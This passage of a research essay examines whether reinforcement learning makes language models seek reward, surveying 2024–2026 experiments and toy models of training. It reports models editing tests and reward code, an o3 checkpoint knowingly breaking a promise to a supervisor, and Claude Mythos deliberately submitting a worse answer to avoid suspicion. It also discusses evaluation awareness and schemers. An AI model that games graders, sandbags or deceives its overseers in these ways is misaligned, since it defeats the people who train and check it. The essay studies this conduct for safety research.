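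Although Qwen3-4B was a smaller model from the same family, it learned to game within about 80 to 100 training steps. By the end of training, it earned its reward by gaming on 79% of test problems. On another 14%, it solved the problem but also tried to overwrite the tests.

The two environments differ in ways that could explain this:

| | EleutherAI | Qwen3-4B environment |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits | 26 kinds, each with its own grader | One loophole that works on every problem |
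| Clues | Hints disguised as specifications, logs or error messages | The name of the grading function in every prompt |
| Gaming | Very slow to appear, if it appeared | From 0.09% before training to 79% after |

When there is a single loophole, each success makes the same trick more likely on every other problem, whereas with 26 kinds of exploit, a success on one problem may not help with the next. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show that this was the cause. *SimHack* (2026) notes that a model's initial rate of gaming helps predict when gaming will rise sharply, but that the training recipe also matters.

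The Qwen models did not simply lack the ability to find exploits. EleutherAI trained four models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When asked to look for exploits, two of the four, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, each found about 35% of the new ones. When nobody asked, GPT-OSS used about 25%, and Qwen used fewer than 5%.

Whether a model finds an exploit seems to depend on the combination of model and environment, rather than on the model alone. The UK AI Security Institute trained two GPT-OSS models on documents that described three exploits, then trained them with rewards in environments where those exploits worked. Neither learned to use them, although two Olmo models did. Yet the larger GPT-OSS model, GPT-OSS 120b, found many exploits without any such documents in the more varied environments of *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*.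 Kimi K2.5, another model in that project, never found the exploit in one group of environments, though its training had also gone less smoothly.

### A maximum that is known

These cases count against the performance claim only if the exploit would have earned more reward than the model's honest work did. Khalifa and colleagues designed their puzzle to make this easy to check. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and its program earns reward if it passes a test. The model can also edit the test or change the puzzle. Either trick works on every problem, so a policy that always cheated would earn the full reward.

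Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The others got better at the puzzle. The researchers then gave models a round of supervised training on about 15,600 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini. The filter had kept every answer that passed the test, including cheats, which made up about 1.2% of the set. Most of the larger models then began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not cheated before, ended up cheating on 96% of problems when it always chose its most probable next word.

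When the researchers removed the cheats from the supervised examples and repeated the same reinforcement learning, the resulting model almost never cheated. It solved about 78% of the problems, roughly 22 points below the maximum, while the same network got much closer in the contaminated run. The performance claim is therefore false for the clean run, unless we allow a very generous tolerance. The training claim still holds because the model's score rose during training, even though training moved the model towards a policy that was not the best available.

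The forecasting rule predicts cheating for all eight models and is wrong about six. Its defenders can say that those six never tried the exploit often enough. The contaminated examples accidentally tested this explanation by demonstrating the exploit, and the results supported it for most of the larger models. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception, because it almost never cheated even after seeing the examples. The number of demonstrations may matter, since the smaller Llama-3.2-3B cheated less than 20% of the time after the original examples, but about 80% of the time after the researchers made cheats 5% or more of a smaller set.

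The unused exploits are also some evidence against the motive claim, at least for these models. The model could see the test file in its prompt and could edit the file. A model that chose its actions by expected reward would have had good reason to cheat on the problems it couldn't solve. It might have overlooked this option, but overlooking it on thousands of problems would suggest that it wasn't trying very hard to find ways to get reward.

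The forecasting rule does much better once a model has learned to cheat. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), researchers copied a model that was gaming about 40% of the time and continued training the copies under different rewards. When they closed two of three loopholes, gaming concentrated on the third, as the rule would predict. Gaming declined under a correct reward, but a separate measure of the model's learned readiness to exploit hardly changed, and gaming returned quickly when the researchers reopened the loopholes. Two models could therefore behave equally honestly under a correct reward and still respond very differently to the next faulty one.

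## Experiments that test for reward-seeking

As long as the grader correctly rewards working code, a model that wants its code to work and a model that wants reward will write the same programs. Gaming often reveals little more about motive, as the special-cased tests showed. To test whether a model is motivated by reward, researchers have to separate the reward from the task in a way that the model can notice.

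### A model that could edit its reward

Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, tested whether a model from Anthropic would rewrite its own reward function. They first trained it on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming, from flattering users to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave it a final task, kept out of training, in which it had access to a copy of the code that computed its reward.

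Turner cites this experiment as evidence that trained systems aren't motivated to tamper with their reward, and says tampering occurred in 8 of 33,000 trials. The paper reports that the model rewrote its reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those it also altered the tests that would have exposed the change. Turner's figure may come from the narrower count of 7. A model that wasn't trained on specification gaming never tampered with the function in 100,000 trials.

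The model trained on the gaming curriculum tampered in 45 of 32,768 trials, or 0.14%. At that rate, the model trained without the curriculum would have tampered about 137 times in its roughly 100,000 trials, so its count of zero was not due to chance. Training on other kinds of gaming made tampering more likely, but it remained very rare.

How strongly the rarity counts against the motive claim depends on how often the model noticed its opportunity. Let $n$ be the probability that the model notices it can change its reward and thinks the change would work, and let $t$ be the probability that it then goes ahead. The experiment measures only the product $nt$, which is about 1 in 700. If the model always noticed, $t$ is also about 1 in 700, which would almost rule out a strong desire for reward. If it noticed in only 1 in 500 trials, $t$ is about two in three.

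Turner reasonably points out that the researchers encouraged gaming as much as they could, so the result is some evidence that the model was not a strong and competent reward-seeker. The evidence would be better if we knew how often the model considered the edit and decided against it. A more capable model might also notice the code but doubt that editing a copy of it would affect its real reward.

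Tests for tampering also miss any model that caters to its grader without interfering with it. Turner observed in December 2025 that nobody had experimental data on this kind of reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues published such data in July 2026.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They measure it by changing those beliefs and checking whether the behaviour changes. The grader can be a reward model in training, an evaluator in a test or a monitor after deployment, so the definition is somewhat broader than the motive claim. The definition excludes the CoastRunners agent, which had no representation of a grader.

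The definition also separates reward-seeking from gaming. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that always adds a line to skip difficult tests, which it may do from habit without considering the reward. Conversely, a reward-seeker may behave well and never game anything.

Their simplest experiment uses a choice of programming style. In Python, a programmer can build a list in one line, with a *list comprehension*, or over several lines, with a for-loop. The choice rarely matters, so a model has little reason to care about it except to please someone. The experiment has four steps:

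1. A language model writes about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and transcripts of meetings, set in a world where OpenAI's automatic code grader rewards comprehensions. It writes as many again in which another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants for-loops.
2. The researchers train a copy of the model under study to predict the text of all these documents, much as in pretraining.
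3. They train a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They give both copies the same programming tasks, with no mention of anyone's preferences, and count how often each uses comprehensions.

If $G$ is the grader, $D$ the other authority, $f$ the use of comprehensions and $\neg f$ the use of loops, the measure is

$$\text{gap} = P(f \mid G \text{ wants } f,\; D \text{ wants } \neg f) \;-\; P(f \mid G \text{ wants } \neg f,\; D \text{ wants } f).$$

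None of the documents shows a model acting on these preferences, because the model under study might simply imitate it.

The experiments include a second authority because early trials without one failed. The researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional European law that required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and used comprehensions. A model that cared only about users might likewise assume that users want whatever the grader rewards.

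A simplified calculation shows what the contrast achieves. Suppose the log-odds of using a comprehension are $b$ from habit, plus $g$ if the grader wants comprehensions and minus $g$ if it wants loops, and likewise plus or minus $d$ for the developer. The two copies then have log-odds of $b+g-d$ and $b-g+d$, which differ by

$$2(g-d).$$

The habit cancels out. If the documents covered only the grader, and the model assumed that the developer agreed with it, the difference would be $2(g+d)$, where $g$ and $d$ are the weights the model gives to the grader and the developer. That can be large even when $g$ is zero. Setting the grader against the developer removes this problem, but it measures only how much more weight the grader has. A model that gave both large, equal weights would show no difference.

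### Keeping a promise

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints of o3 from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. Their most striking result comes from a test of honesty in which a model must finish a programming task with a restricted file-editing tool. To get the necessary rights, it has to promise a supervisor that it will never use the tool, so it can finish only by breaking its promise.

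One copy of each checkpoint trained on documents in which the grader rewards finishing tasks at any cost and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other trained on the reverse. They broke the promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

In one transcript, which the researchers chose for its clarity, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasoned that graders usually check whether the tests pass, wrote "This is explicit deception", and used the tool.

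This is much better evidence about motive than a special-cased test. If a model's only motive were to finish the task, or to appear to have finished it, it should break its promise about equally often in both copies. Both sets of documents also praise honesty and completion, but they differ in who wants which.

The individual rates are harder to interpret than the gap. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. The documents saying that the grader rewards completion therefore changed little, as we would expect if the model already assumed this, and most of the gap came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent in general. The documents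 evidently do more than change one belief, but a side effect shared by both copies largely cancels in the comparison.

The pattern recurred in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. Both tests set the grader only against OpenAI's leadership, so they can't show whether the late checkpoint had become more responsive to the grader in particular or to any authority it had read about.

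### Fourteen coding evaluations

The experiments on programming style cover three choices: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or letting the program fail. The four authorities are the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, which make six pairs. Testing each choice with every pair in both directions required 36 fine-tuned models for each of four checkpoints.

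Højmark and colleagues tested these models on 14 coding evaluations. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever rival it faced, while the gaps between the other authorities changed much less. The table gives the estimated probability that the grader's gap was larger at the late checkpoint than at the early one:

| Evaluation | Against users | Against leadership | Against the law |
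|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python problems | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Coding with a broken promise | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Exercises from a coding benchmark | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 14 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

These are probabilities that the gap grew at all, not estimates of how much it grew. For the three pairs without the grader, the corresponding probabilities for the average were 0.623, 0.835 and 0.980.

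Ten of the 14 evaluations put the model in an alignment dilemma, such as whether to disable a monitor, and measure only the style of the code it writes, so the average doesn't fairly represent programming work. The researchers added these ten because they expected ambiguous situations to make models think more about grading. The benchmark exercises are closer to ordinary work, and the evidence for an increase on them is weak.

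A probability of 1.000 also overstates the certainty. All 14 evaluations used the same fine-tuned models, so an oddity in one model could affect every evaluation. The calculation accounts for the limited number of programs in each test but not for chance differences between fine-tuning runs. To estimate those differences, the researchers ran one setting five times on a smaller model, with an earlier recipe. The rates stayed within six percentage points of one another, though any two runs shared more than 80% of their documents.

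The measure is also ambiguous, because it depends on $g-d$ and so grows if the model gives either more weight to the grader or less to the rival. If the late checkpoint had given less weight to users, the leadership and the law alike, the gaps between those three would have stayed flat, as they did. But the grader's lead over the fictional law also grew, and the fictional law presumably had little weight to lose, so the grader's weight probably increased.

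### Models whose motive is known

To check the method on models with known motives, Højmark and colleagues used imitation to train three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. When the grader was set against users, for example, the version trained to please the grader showed a gap of 81 points in the grader's favour.

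The version that pleased users did less well. On the other three evaluations, its average gap slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to the model rather than the method, partly because this version had learned its persona least well. When asked directly, it named users as its priority 82% of the time, while the other two versions named theirs 99% and 94% of the time.

But in a test of the models' behaviour before they read any documents, the version for users chose its own authority's option in 72% of cases, compared with 67% for the grader version and 70% for the leadership version. With only 54 trials per model, these differences mean little, but the test gives no sign that the user version's persona was weak. A better argument is that the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and that training moved the gap towards users on all four evaluations.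 The method therefore seems better at detecting a change in motive than at establishing which motive is strongest.

A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research had trained by reinforcement on coding tasks, both of which had learned to edit the files that tested their programs. Højmark and colleagues had no part in that training, and they reused the same documents and settings as before. On short Python problems, the average gap in the grader's favour for comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that gamed. In Kimi K2.5 it rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood already had the impression that the training had affected gpt-oss more strongly.

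The gpt-oss model seems to have learned something more general than a set of tricks for passing tests, at least for short programming problems. A model that had learned only such tricks would have no reason to change its programming style when it learns that the grader prefers another one. The documents never mention editing tests, which has nothing to do with comprehensions. The result for Kimi is compatible with a much weaker tendency, and neither result shows that training to game always has this effect.

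### Remembering what the grader wants

A late checkpoint might show a larger gap because it is better at using what it has read. All four checkpoints could state the grader's preferences when asked directly, but later checkpoints were more likely to mention them while programming. Among the longest fifth of reasoning texts from the ten added evaluations, about 11% from the late checkpoint mentioned a preference from the documents, compared with about 1% from the early one.

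Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only samples in which the model recalled the preferences correctly. The average gap between the grader and each rival still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 in each case. This result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the restriction kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's samples on each of the ten added evaluations, and none on several.

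When the o3 checkpoints considered a preference on the four original evaluations, it was nearly always the grader's. They almost never mentioned what users or the leadership wanted, or what the law required. This limits what the results on style can show, since a model that uses single quotation marks because it has thought only of the grader has not knowingly overruled its developers. The promise-breaking transcript, where the model recalled both preferences, is a clearer case of knowingly overruling them.

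Thinking of the grader first may be part of seeking reward. The three models with known motives also recalled their own authority's preferences best. But long training on code might also lead a model to associate programming more closely with graders than with company leaders, without making it care more about reward. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely connected with programming, but they have not run the test. Their results in the alignment dilemmas count somewhat against the code-training explanation, although those tasks also involved writing code.

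Another possibility is that later checkpoints found the documents about the grader more believable than the rest. On a scale from 1 to 20, the late checkpoint rated the documents' realism 0.2 to 0.9 points lower than the early one did, and the drop was similar for every authority. The researchers treat this as weak evidence against this possibility, since a model's stated rating may not reflect how much the document changed its beliefs.

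### Models that recognise the test

Stating the preferences in the prompt would take much less work. Højmark and colleagues tried this too, and both the early and late o3 checkpoints tended to favour the grader. But the gap did not consistently grow from the early checkpoint to the late one, and it was larger at the early checkpoint when the preferences were in the system or developer part of the prompt. In five further evaluations, the early checkpoint scored higher on two, the late one scored higher on two, and they tied on the fifth.

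The researchers think the late checkpoint more often treated the stated conflict as a test and responded to what it thought the testers wanted. A small change to the prompt can reverse the result of such a test, as it did for GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model that had undergone safety training. When the preferences were in the user's message, GPT-5.5 favoured the grader by 19 points over one rival and 40 over another. After the researchers added a line labelling the task "subtle_bug", it favoured the rivals over the grader by 9 and 5 points.

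The two methods therefore gave different results for the same checkpoints, and the researchers trust the one that matched their expectations. They have some independent evidence for this choice. Reasoning about the evaluation became more common during training, and the late checkpoint was worse at following instructions unrelated to graders, which would shrink its gap for reasons other than reward-seeking. However, transcripts in which a model clearly recognised the test and then chose against the grader were rare. Højmark and colleagues accept that the evidence from the prompts and the reasoning would look much the same if reward-seeking had not increased.

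The method worked reliably only after many revisions to the documents and training recipe. A negative result on a new model is therefore hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents didn't work. The positive results on Redwood's models are more convincing in this respect, since the recipe was already fixed.

Models could also come to recognise the documents as fake. The researchers scanned about 80,000 responses for signs of this and found one, in which a model wrote that its information about the grader might be a "red herring". The scan could only detect doubts that a model wrote down. One of the researchers expects that fake documents may stop working on more capable models, which are better at detecting claims that don't fit with the rest of what they have learned.

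### Safety training

The o3 results come from a late training checkpoint that nobody outside OpenAI used. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* compares this checkpoint with the released o3. When a hint about reward conflicted with a direct instruction, the checkpoint followed the hint consistently more often than the released model did. Safety training came between the two, so it probably reduced the behaviour.

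People disagree about what explains the reduction. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one commenter thought that the released model mostly avoided the exploit for the right reasons, reasoning that OpenAI was unlikely to have trained it on such an artificial task. One of the researchers replied that the released o3 still games its tests in use, and that it behaves well partly because it recognises alignment evaluations. Both could be right, since safety training might remove some of the tendency and hide the rest. Running the contrastive experiment on the released model would be informative, but Højmark and colleagues don't report doing so.

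Safety training doesn't necessarily remove sensitivity to the grader. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b, as released by OpenAI, already showed a gap of 33 points. Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic experiment that suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of a grader during coding tasks. The model's behaviour changed and its reward fell. Anthropic describes the changes as mostly in style and presentation, so they show that the representation affects the model's behaviour, but not that reward is an important goal for it.

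### Reward as an end or as a means

Even a perfect measurement of a model's sensitivity to the grader would not show why the model tries to satisfy it. The model might value reward for its own sake, or it might satisfy the grader as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining. Højmark and colleagues count both kinds of model as reward-seeking, because both do what they believe the grader rewards while someone is watching. The two could behave very differently once the grader no longer has power over them.

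The commenter who defended o3's safety training thought the toy environment could help distinguish a model that wants immediate reward from one with a hidden long-term aim. A model with a hidden aim would be unwise to follow the hint, because that would reveal its misalignment for a trivial gain. A model that follows the hint is therefore more likely to want the immediate reward.

The researcher was not persuaded. No training had punished the late checkpoint for looking misaligned, so it had little reason to expect bad consequences from following the hint. It might also judge, perhaps correctly, that nobody would retrain a model heavily over a toy exploit. And a model that began to seek reward as a means might come to do so by habit, without thinking about its original aim. The researcher thought that loose evidence of reward-seeking can't rule out a covert long-term goal in other models,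 but did not believe that this model was pursuing one.

The motive claim is true in either case, but the distinction matters for Turner's original argument about systems that value reward for its own sake.

### Turner's conditions for being wrong

Turner's prediction of December 2025 is about behaviour rather than ultimate aims. To refute it, a published result would have to show a system that chooses reward over the task more than 70% of the time across diverse tasks, that learned to do so from standard reinforcement learning without instructions or demonstrations, and that tries to influence the reward signal itself.

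The late o3 checkpoint's 87% doesn't count as passing the 70% threshold, because the grader in that case rewarded completing the task. The other copy comes closer. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise only 9% of the time, so in up to 91% of cases it gave up completing the task and did what it thought would be rewarded. However, an honest model would also keep its promise, and the documents had made honesty more prominent. The choice between comprehensions and loops doesn't help either, since a model can complete the task in both styles.

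In a clearer case, a late checkpoint was asked for an odd number and returned 4 because a note beside the request indicated that the grader rewarded even numbers. Højmark and colleagues present this as an example, and it is a single artificial task rather than the diverse set Turner asked for.

The o3 checkpoints probably meet the requirement of standard training, since they came from a real training run. The document training could be considered non-standard, but the documents neither instructed the model to seek reward nor demonstrated it. They supplied beliefs about the grader, and the model's tendency to act on those beliefs grew during the earlier reinforcement learning. The gpt-oss model that learned by imitation to please graders clearly does not meet the requirement.

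The hardest requirement to meet is that the model attempts to influence the reward signal. In evaluations designed to elicit reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints searched for grading scripts or similar files in roughly a quarter to a third of samples where they could run commands. Searching for a grader doesn't alter it, and Højmark and colleagues say it does not establish an intent to cheat. They also cite a case from Anthropic in which Claude Mythos obtained the correct answers without permission and submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This might count as deceiving whatever assigns the reward, but one case is not enough to establish a 70% preference.

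Redwood's models had learned to edit their test files, which is close to altering the reward function. But when Højmark and colleagues later gave them problems with an impossible test, the gpt-oss version edited the test file only 2% of the time and the Kimi version 13%. These rates were measured after the document training, which may have weakened the habit. The Qwen3-4B model described earlier gamed far more than 70% of its problems, but it did so in one environment with one loophole, and nobody had offered it a choice between reward and the task across different settings.

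None of these results meets all three conditions. Neither Turner's prediction nor a second one he made alongside it appears to have been resolved by early December 2026. Refuting the second would also require evidence that the preference came from reinforcement and not from stories about AI in the pretraining text. Researchers could, for example, reproduce the preference in a model that had never read about AI, or show that it persists after they remove the stereotype of the misbehaving AI.

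The 2026 results do count against a broader denial of the motive claim. On at least some tasks, the late o3 checkpoint based its actions partly on what it expected the grader to reward, and this tendency had grown during reinforcement learning.

To test his prediction directly, researchers would give checkpoints from an ordinary training run many kinds of task and an editable record of their reward. They would have to make the record believable, perhaps with the same kind of documents, and check that the models noticed they could edit it. Otherwise, a low rate of tampering would be as hard to interpret as the 45 cases in 2024.

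## Models that predict from more than the reward

Most models in Khalifa and colleagues' number puzzle never used an exploit that would have earned them full reward. The forecasting rule wrongly predicted that they would, because it is based only on which behaviour scores highest. It also does not predict how long training takes to produce a tendency such as the reward-seeking that grew in o3. Several rival models of training are meant to improve on the rule by including how likely each behaviour was at the start and whether it ever occurs during training.

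### Growth from a starting probability

The simplest rival assumes that a behaviour's probability grows at a rate equal to the difference between its reward and the average. If behaviour $i$ has probability $p_i$ and reward $R_i$, and $\bar R$ is the policy's average reward, then

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(R_i - \bar R),$$

where $t$ measures the amount of training. Dividing by $p_i$ gives the growth rate of $\log p_i$. The average $\bar R$ is the same for every behaviour, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

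$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = R_i - R_j, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{p_i(t)}{p_j(t)} = \frac{p_i(0)}{p_j(0)}\,e^{(R_i-R_j)t}.$$

A behaviour's probability is therefore proportional to its starting probability times $e^{R_i t}$. Biologists use the same equation to describe how variants spread through a population. It also has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting probability as the initial belief and $e^{(R_i-R_j)t}$ as the likelihood ratio.

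Behaviours with equal reward keep their starting ratio. If a model writes tidy programs three times as often as untidy ones before training, and the grader ignores tidiness, the ratio will still be three to one afterwards. The forecasting rule makes no prediction here, just as it made none about whether the CoinRun agent would go to the coin or the wall.

Suppose that honest work earns an average reward of 0.8 and an exploit earns 1.0, but that the starting model uses the exploit only once in a million attempts. The model will use the exploit as often as honest work when $e^{0.2t}$ reaches a million, which takes about 69 units of training. Halfway there, it would use the exploit only about once in a thousand attempts, so a developer who stopped then would see almost no gaming. By 104 units, it would use the exploit 99.9% of the time.

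The equation describes an average over unlimited attempts, and a real run makes a limited number. If the exploit stays at its starting rate, the probability that it never occurs in 100,000 attempts is

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90.$$

About nine runs in ten would therefore never try the exploit, and in the tenth a chance success might make it more frequent. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues more generally that exploration determines which behaviours and motives the reward ever evaluates. Runs from the same starting model could end quite differently, although the forecasting rule makes the same prediction for all of them.

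### How closely training follows the equation

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a similar equation for reinforcement learning of language models. The change in an answer's probability is again proportional to its current probability, but it also depends on how training on other answers affects that probability and on chance variation between batches. A network might therefore become more likely to use an exploit it has never tried after training rewards something similar.

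The plain policy gradient also differs from the growth equation in how it treats behaviours with the same reward. Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's state before reinforcement shapes what it learns, simulated a policy with a separate adjustable score for each of three behaviours. Each update changes a behaviour's score in proportion to $p_i(R_i - \bar R)$. Of two behaviours with the same reward, the more common one gets the larger push because the policy samples it more often. Geodesic proves that if two behaviours share the highest reward and a third earns less, whichever of the two starts ahead keeps increasing its lead.

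The growth equation and the plain policy gradient therefore make different predictions about the tidy programs, and researchers could test which is more accurate. Geodesic suggests teaching models a harmless habit, such as calling bugs "goblins" in their reasoning, at several starting rates, and then training them with a reward that doesn't depend on the habit. The growth equation predicts that the odds of using the word will stay the same, whereas the plain policy gradient predicts that whichever option was more common at the start will become more common.

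They also disagree about rare exploits. If honest work and the exploit are the only two behaviours and $p$ is the probability of the exploit, the plain policy gradient gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 0.4\,p(1-p).$$

If the exploit starts at one in a million, it then needs about 2.5 million units to draw level, instead of 69. Real networks don't store a separate score for each behaviour, so neither figure is a forecast for a language model. But the gap between them shows how much depends on details the forecasting rule ignores.

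Geodesic simulated the same rewards, assuming that a model can solve 80% of its tasks honestly and that a hack always works. When the hack started out rare, the policy first learned to do honest work and turned to the hack only after much more training. In some runs with small batches and large steps, the policy found the hack early by chance, even from starting points that usually led to honest work.

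### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Longer training doesn't always remove the influence of the starting model. With a penalty for drifting from it, training aims for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\left[R(a) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\right],$$

where $\pi_0$ is again the starting model and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. To find that policy, define

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{R(a)/\beta}}{Z},$$

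where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta \log Z - \beta \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi^*(a)}.$$

The sum is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the optimum, and each behaviour's probability under it is its starting probability times $e^{R/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

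With a penalty weight of 0.1, training multiplies the ratio of exploits to honest work by $e^{0.2/0.1}$, or about 7.4. The exploit rises from one attempt in a million to about seven in a million, and further training would not raise it further. Stopping the growth equation after 10 units gives the same result. The weight would have to be about 0.014 for the exploit to become as common as honest work.

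This policy maximises reward minus the penalty and still almost never uses the exploit. Counting the penalty as part of the reward could make the forecasting rule fit this case, but the best policy would then depend on the starting model, and studying the grader and the task would no longer be enough to find it.

### When the forecasting rule is right

The forecasting rule is a limiting case of these models. In the growth equation, the probability of the highest-scoring behaviour approaches 1 as $t$ goes to infinity, provided that it starts above zero. The same happens in the penalised optimum as $\beta$ falls to zero. Geodesic's simulated policy also eventually converges to the highest reward if we ignore sampling randomness.

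For a run of ordinary length, the growth equation implies that the forecasting rule is right once the reward gap multiplied by the amount of training clearly exceeds the logarithm of the rival's head start. In the toy version of the boat race, circling earned 12 points and racing earned 10, and the agent circled in a tenth of its first attempts. If we rescale the rewards so that circling earns 1, circling becomes as common as racing after 13 units of training. We should therefore expect the rule to work better for game-playing agents that begin with random actions than for language models, which may begin with a strong habit of doing something else.

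The growth equation can also fail because it treats every complete behaviour as separately adjustable. For the machine with two switches, it predicts that training will end with both on, because this behaviour starts with a probability of 4% and earns twice as much as leaving both off. But the policy in that example set each switch independently and ended with both off. Geodesic leaves open whether a different kind of policy could settle on a worse solution than its own did, and the two-switch example shows that one could.

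### Selection among motives

The same reasoning can apply to what goes on inside a model. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) treats an AI's decisions as the combined effect of many *cognitive patterns*, meaning computations that influence its actions. One pattern might make a robot reach for trash whenever it sees some. Reinforcement gives a pattern more influence if it leads to actions that earn reward. A *motivation* is a pattern that favours actions predicted to lead to a particular result.

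The behavioural selection model uses fitness and "implicit priors" to predict which patterns a finished AI will have. Mallen and Shlegeris define a pattern's fitness as how strongly its actions cause the pattern to be selected. The implicit priors cover everything else that makes a pattern more or less likely, including habits from pretraining.

One way to estimate a pattern's fitness is to draw a diagram of causes. In one example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model, and reward determines which patterns still have influence when people use the agent. Suppose that a pattern aims to increase the reward recorded in a log file. If the agent can edit the file directly, doing so doesn't strengthen the pattern, because training doesn't use the file. If the easiest way to increase the recorded number is to pass the tests, training strengthens the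 pattern. A pattern's fitness can therefore depend on what the agent is able to do.

Mallen and Shlegeris find three families of motivation that are as fit as possible in this example:

- *Fitness-seekers* want to be selected, or want something closely tied to it, such as reward.
- *Schemers* want something that being selected would help them get later, such as long-term power.
- A *kludge* is a collection of narrower motivations, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model, that together produce the highest-scoring behaviour.

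All three families can earn the maximum reward, so the forecasting rule doesn't distinguish between them, but the priors in the behavioural selection model do. Mallen and Shlegeris compare the result to a Bayesian posterior and warn against simply picking the motivation that selection favours most. They don't expect even dangerously capable AIs to behave with maximum fitness, and they think many current models finish training without using some exploits because the models never explored them.

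Geodesic simulated a simple case with one ineffective motive, one aligned and one misaligned. The aligned and misaligned motives led to equally good work in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Runs with different starting mixtures of the two looked identical throughout training, but only those that began with more of the aligned motive behaved well in new situations. Barzdukas and colleagues, whom Geodesic cites, produced similar learning in language models, although they had deliberately built those models as mixtures.

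Selection continues after reinforcement, because developers test a model before releasing it and may change the training if they dislike the results. Redwood Research uses this to distinguish fitness-seekers that would otherwise be hard to tell apart. In an "honest test", developers truthfully offer a model control of its own reward inside an isolated system. A model that wants reward on its current task should accept, even if developers then decide not to release it, while one that wants influence after release should refuse.

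If developers keep rejecting models that take the offer, they may end up with models that want influence, which are harder to detect. The forecasting rule could not predict this from the training reward, because that reward is the same throughout. But a model may not trust an honest test, so a refusal would be weak evidence about its motive.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A kludge works only in situations for which training has already produced a suitable habit. Mallen and Shlegeris argue that when a model is placed in a new environment and can predict what would score well there, training will strengthen a more general motive, such as seeking reward. They also think a kludge could be enough if developers only ever use a few kinds of reward.

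*Physics of RL*, published in March 2026, turns this argument into a toy mathematical model. It sorts attempts at a task into those where the model being trained reasons about getting reward and those where it relies on local skill. Both approaches can improve until they earn the maximum reward. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win by starting out more effective, as long as local skill doesn't improve too quickly, or by improving much faster. The reward function alone doesn't determine whether either condition holds.

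Adding environments changes the outcome because learning in one carries over to others. In the simulations, a model with a weaker initial tendency to seek reward needed more environments before reward-seeking took over, and the boundary was close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. The post calls this relationship a scaling law. It depends on the assumption that reward-seeking is more effective on average than local skill and carries over at least as well.

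The toy model adds up what carries over from every environment, so more environments also mean more training. It therefore does not show whether more variety would favour reward-seeking if the total amount of training stayed fixed.

A simplified calculation shows how it could. Suppose reward-seeking and a local habit earn the same reward, and each gets a total push of $T$, spread evenly over $N$ kinds of task. A fraction $c_R$ of each push towards reward-seeking carries over to every other kind of task, and a fraction $c_L$ of each push towards the local habit does. On any one task, the log-odds of reward-seeking over the habit then rise by

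$$(c_R - c_L)\,T\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right).$$

Suppose $T$ is 15, reward-seeking carries over completely, the habit doesn't carry over at all, and reward-seeking starts at one in a million. With one kind of task, reward-seeking stays at that level. With two it reaches 0.2%, with ten 42% and with twenty 61%. If only half of each push towards reward-seeking carries over, ten kinds of task bring it to less than 0.1%. The effect of variety depends heavily on how well reward-seeking carries over compared with the alternatives, and it disappears if useful habits carry over just as well. A commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic probably generalises very well and has nothing to do with seeking reward.

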